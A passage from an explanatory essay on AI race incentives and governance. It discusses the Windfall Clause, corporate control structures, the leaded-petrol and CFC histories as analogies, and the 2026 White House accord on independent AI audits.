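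A government could enforce a deposit against a company within its borders if it noticed the launch in time, but nobody could easily enforce one against the government itself. A player who expected AGI to bring lasting dominance might also be willing to lose even a huge deposit. Sharing the prize weakens that temptation, but the loser has to trust the winner to pay after the winner has become far more powerful.

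Both remedies require outsiders to see what developers are doing, which can be dangerous. Nobody needs to hurry if monitoring shows that every rival is years from AGI, but if it shows that one is nearly finished, Tan expects the player behind to launch an unsafe system rather than lose. Assuring developers of a share in the prize matters most in that situation.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a voluntary but legally binding commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. Companies would sign before anyone knows which of them will win the race. For example, a company might promise half of all yearly profit above 1% of world output (a little over $1 trillion). No company has ever earned that much, so signing would cost almost nothing today, though a company that expected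 to win might still refuse.

Tan treats the clause as a way to pay the loser. In his model, neither developer gains by going first if the winner gives the loser half of the prize. Giving that half to the public instead only doubles the threshold, from $100 billion to $200 billion, because the loser still gets almost nothing. The original version, which pays the public, is therefore better at spreading the benefits of AI than at slowing a race.

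It would restrain a selfish developer with no rivals a little more, because launching early would bring less profit. But the developer could still gain fame, power and a longer life. Enforcement is also doubtful, since a company with profits on that scale could afford to fight the claim for years or hide its earnings in subsidiaries, and one that controlled a superintelligence might not need to obey courts at all. The best argument for signing early is that governments and the public could hold a company to a clear promise while it was still too weak to defy them.

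### Changing who controls the company

Charges are meant to make selfish people behave better. Another approach is to put different people in control. A *public-benefit corporation* is a company that seeks profit but also has a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, that purpose, and the interests of the people the company affects.

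This protects considerate directors by making it harder for shareholders to sue them if they cancel a profitable launch because it might kill people. It does much less to restrain selfish directors, who can say they weighed the public interest and found that the launch served it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so strangers who bear the risk cannot.

A non-profit parent goes further, because its directors need not own any shares. Someone who makes no money from a launch has reason to refuse a 1% risk of extinction even if they care very little about strangers. The risk to their own life, valued at an expected loss of $100,000, might be enough to deter them. The hope of a longer life, or loyalty to colleagues who would get rich, could still tempt them to launch.

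Legal control may also give a board little power in a crisis. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This showed how investors and employees can overrule a board on which they have no votes, though the dispute wasn't openly about extinction. A non-profit is more likely to keep control if it can pay for research without investors, but the most advanced AI is too expensive for almost any charity.

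### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Leaded petrol and CFCs show what companies do when a profitable product turns out to harm nearly everyone a little, though neither threatened human extinction. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped invent both.

In December 1921, Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Ethanol worked too, but General Motors couldn't control the market for it with a patent. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill. The makers suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926, the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted research to continue.

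For the next forty years, the industry paid for most of that research. Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the additive's seller, the Ethyl Corporation, argued that some lead in the body was natural and that small amounts were harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. When the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to use less lead in 1973, Ethyl sued, and lost in 1976. Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

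The people who defended leaded petrol, and their children, breathed the same air as everyone else. But their own share of the harm was too small to change their minds, as the argument from private gain predicts. Lawsuits didn't help much, because nobody could trace one child's lost intelligence to one company's fuel. Regulation did help, and so did a change in another industry's interests. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, and carmakers needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins them.

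Around 1930, Midgley's team developed gases called CFCs for refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if scientists showed that they endangered health, but it opposed regulation. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely.

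British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986, DuPont supported international limits, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But on 4 March 1988, DuPont told three American senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

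People disagree about why DuPont changed its position on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that it expected to profit from a ban, which would force customers to buy substitutes that cost more and that few competitors could make. That fits DuPont's support for limits in 1986, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. But its substitutes were still years from the market then, and its reversal in March 1988 came nine days after the new evidence. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, so it could act on the evidence without losing much income.

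Whichever motive mattered more, customers wouldn't pay extra for substitutes while CFCs were cheap and legal, so the rules gave a selfish company a reason to develop safer products. An AI company with a safer but more expensive method might likewise welcome a law requiring everyone to use a method at least as safe. The comparison is weaker for a company whose dangerous product brings in nearly all of its revenue. Both histories also took decades, during which scientists could measure the damage and try to persuade governments, which nobody could do after an extinction.

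### What governments and companies have agreed

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar market failure in the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and those that do invest may lose customers to faster rivals. It is also unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, because responsibility for an accident may be divided among the developer, the company that built an application on its model, the business that deployed it and the user. The report recommends no particular policy but warns that acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof could leave people unprotected.

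Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues held developers and governments most responsible for AI's risks. The study defines responsibility by who can reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if people carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, only five risks remained above 10%, although all 24 were still above 5%. These are opinions about disasters that mostly fall far short of extinction, but they suggest that ordinary rules could help even if nobody can design a perfect charge.

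The United States has so far relied on promises. An executive order in June 2026 offered to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that developers could choose whether to take part. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, it asks each company for four things:

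- controls that monitor its models in training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It says that turning the recommendations into law later may make sense. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

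On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord doesn't charge developers for taking risks. The government won't appoint the auditors or prescribe a single way of testing, so companies can choose auditors who are easy to satisfy. Earlier promises of this kind were fragile. In 2023, AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. After the 2024 election, only some of the 16 signatories that FedScoop contacted for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* explicitly said they would keep them.

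Insurers need someone to tell them how careful a company is, juries need estimates of how close a near miss came to catastrophe, and someone must issue certificates for a deposit scheme. If auditors learn to do this work well, charging developers for risk becomes more practical. In early October, a White House task force had 120 days to make recommendations on federal oversight, though Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that it prefers voluntary standards.

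### Would rules help giants or reckless rivals?

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and deposits more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from competition. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. A law demanding $2 million in assets would shut out poorer owners who would gladly pay the $100,000 and run the plant fairly safely. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also accepts that such requirements may wrongly exclude people who own little.

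Insurance burdens small companies less than an asset requirement does, because they have to pay only the premium. Rules that apply only to the most capable systems would also spare most small companies, which don't build them. For a technology that could kill everyone, having fewer developers has an advantage, because fewer people could launch it by mistake. That is a reason to restrict the number of developers, but it doesn't justify letting the largest ones write the restrictions.

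The other common objection is that rules slow down careful developers and let careless ones get ahead, which could raise the total risk. Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. Weil replies that liability would slow a company down noticeably only when the harm it expects to cause approaches the benefits, which is when it should slow down. Foreign developers would be liable for harm they did in a country with strict rules, but that country's courts might be unable to collect if the developers owned nothing there. Treaties could help by requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments.

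This reply works better for companies than for governments, which are usually immune from lawsuits. Weil also notes that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial penalties. If the careless rival is a foreign government, only an agreement with that government will restrain it.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, so staying out meant losing customers. A similar agreement on AI could deny advanced chips or market access to countries that let their developers ignore the rules. It would work only if members controlled most of the chips and customers, and if a country that refused to join couldn't build a dangerous system without them.
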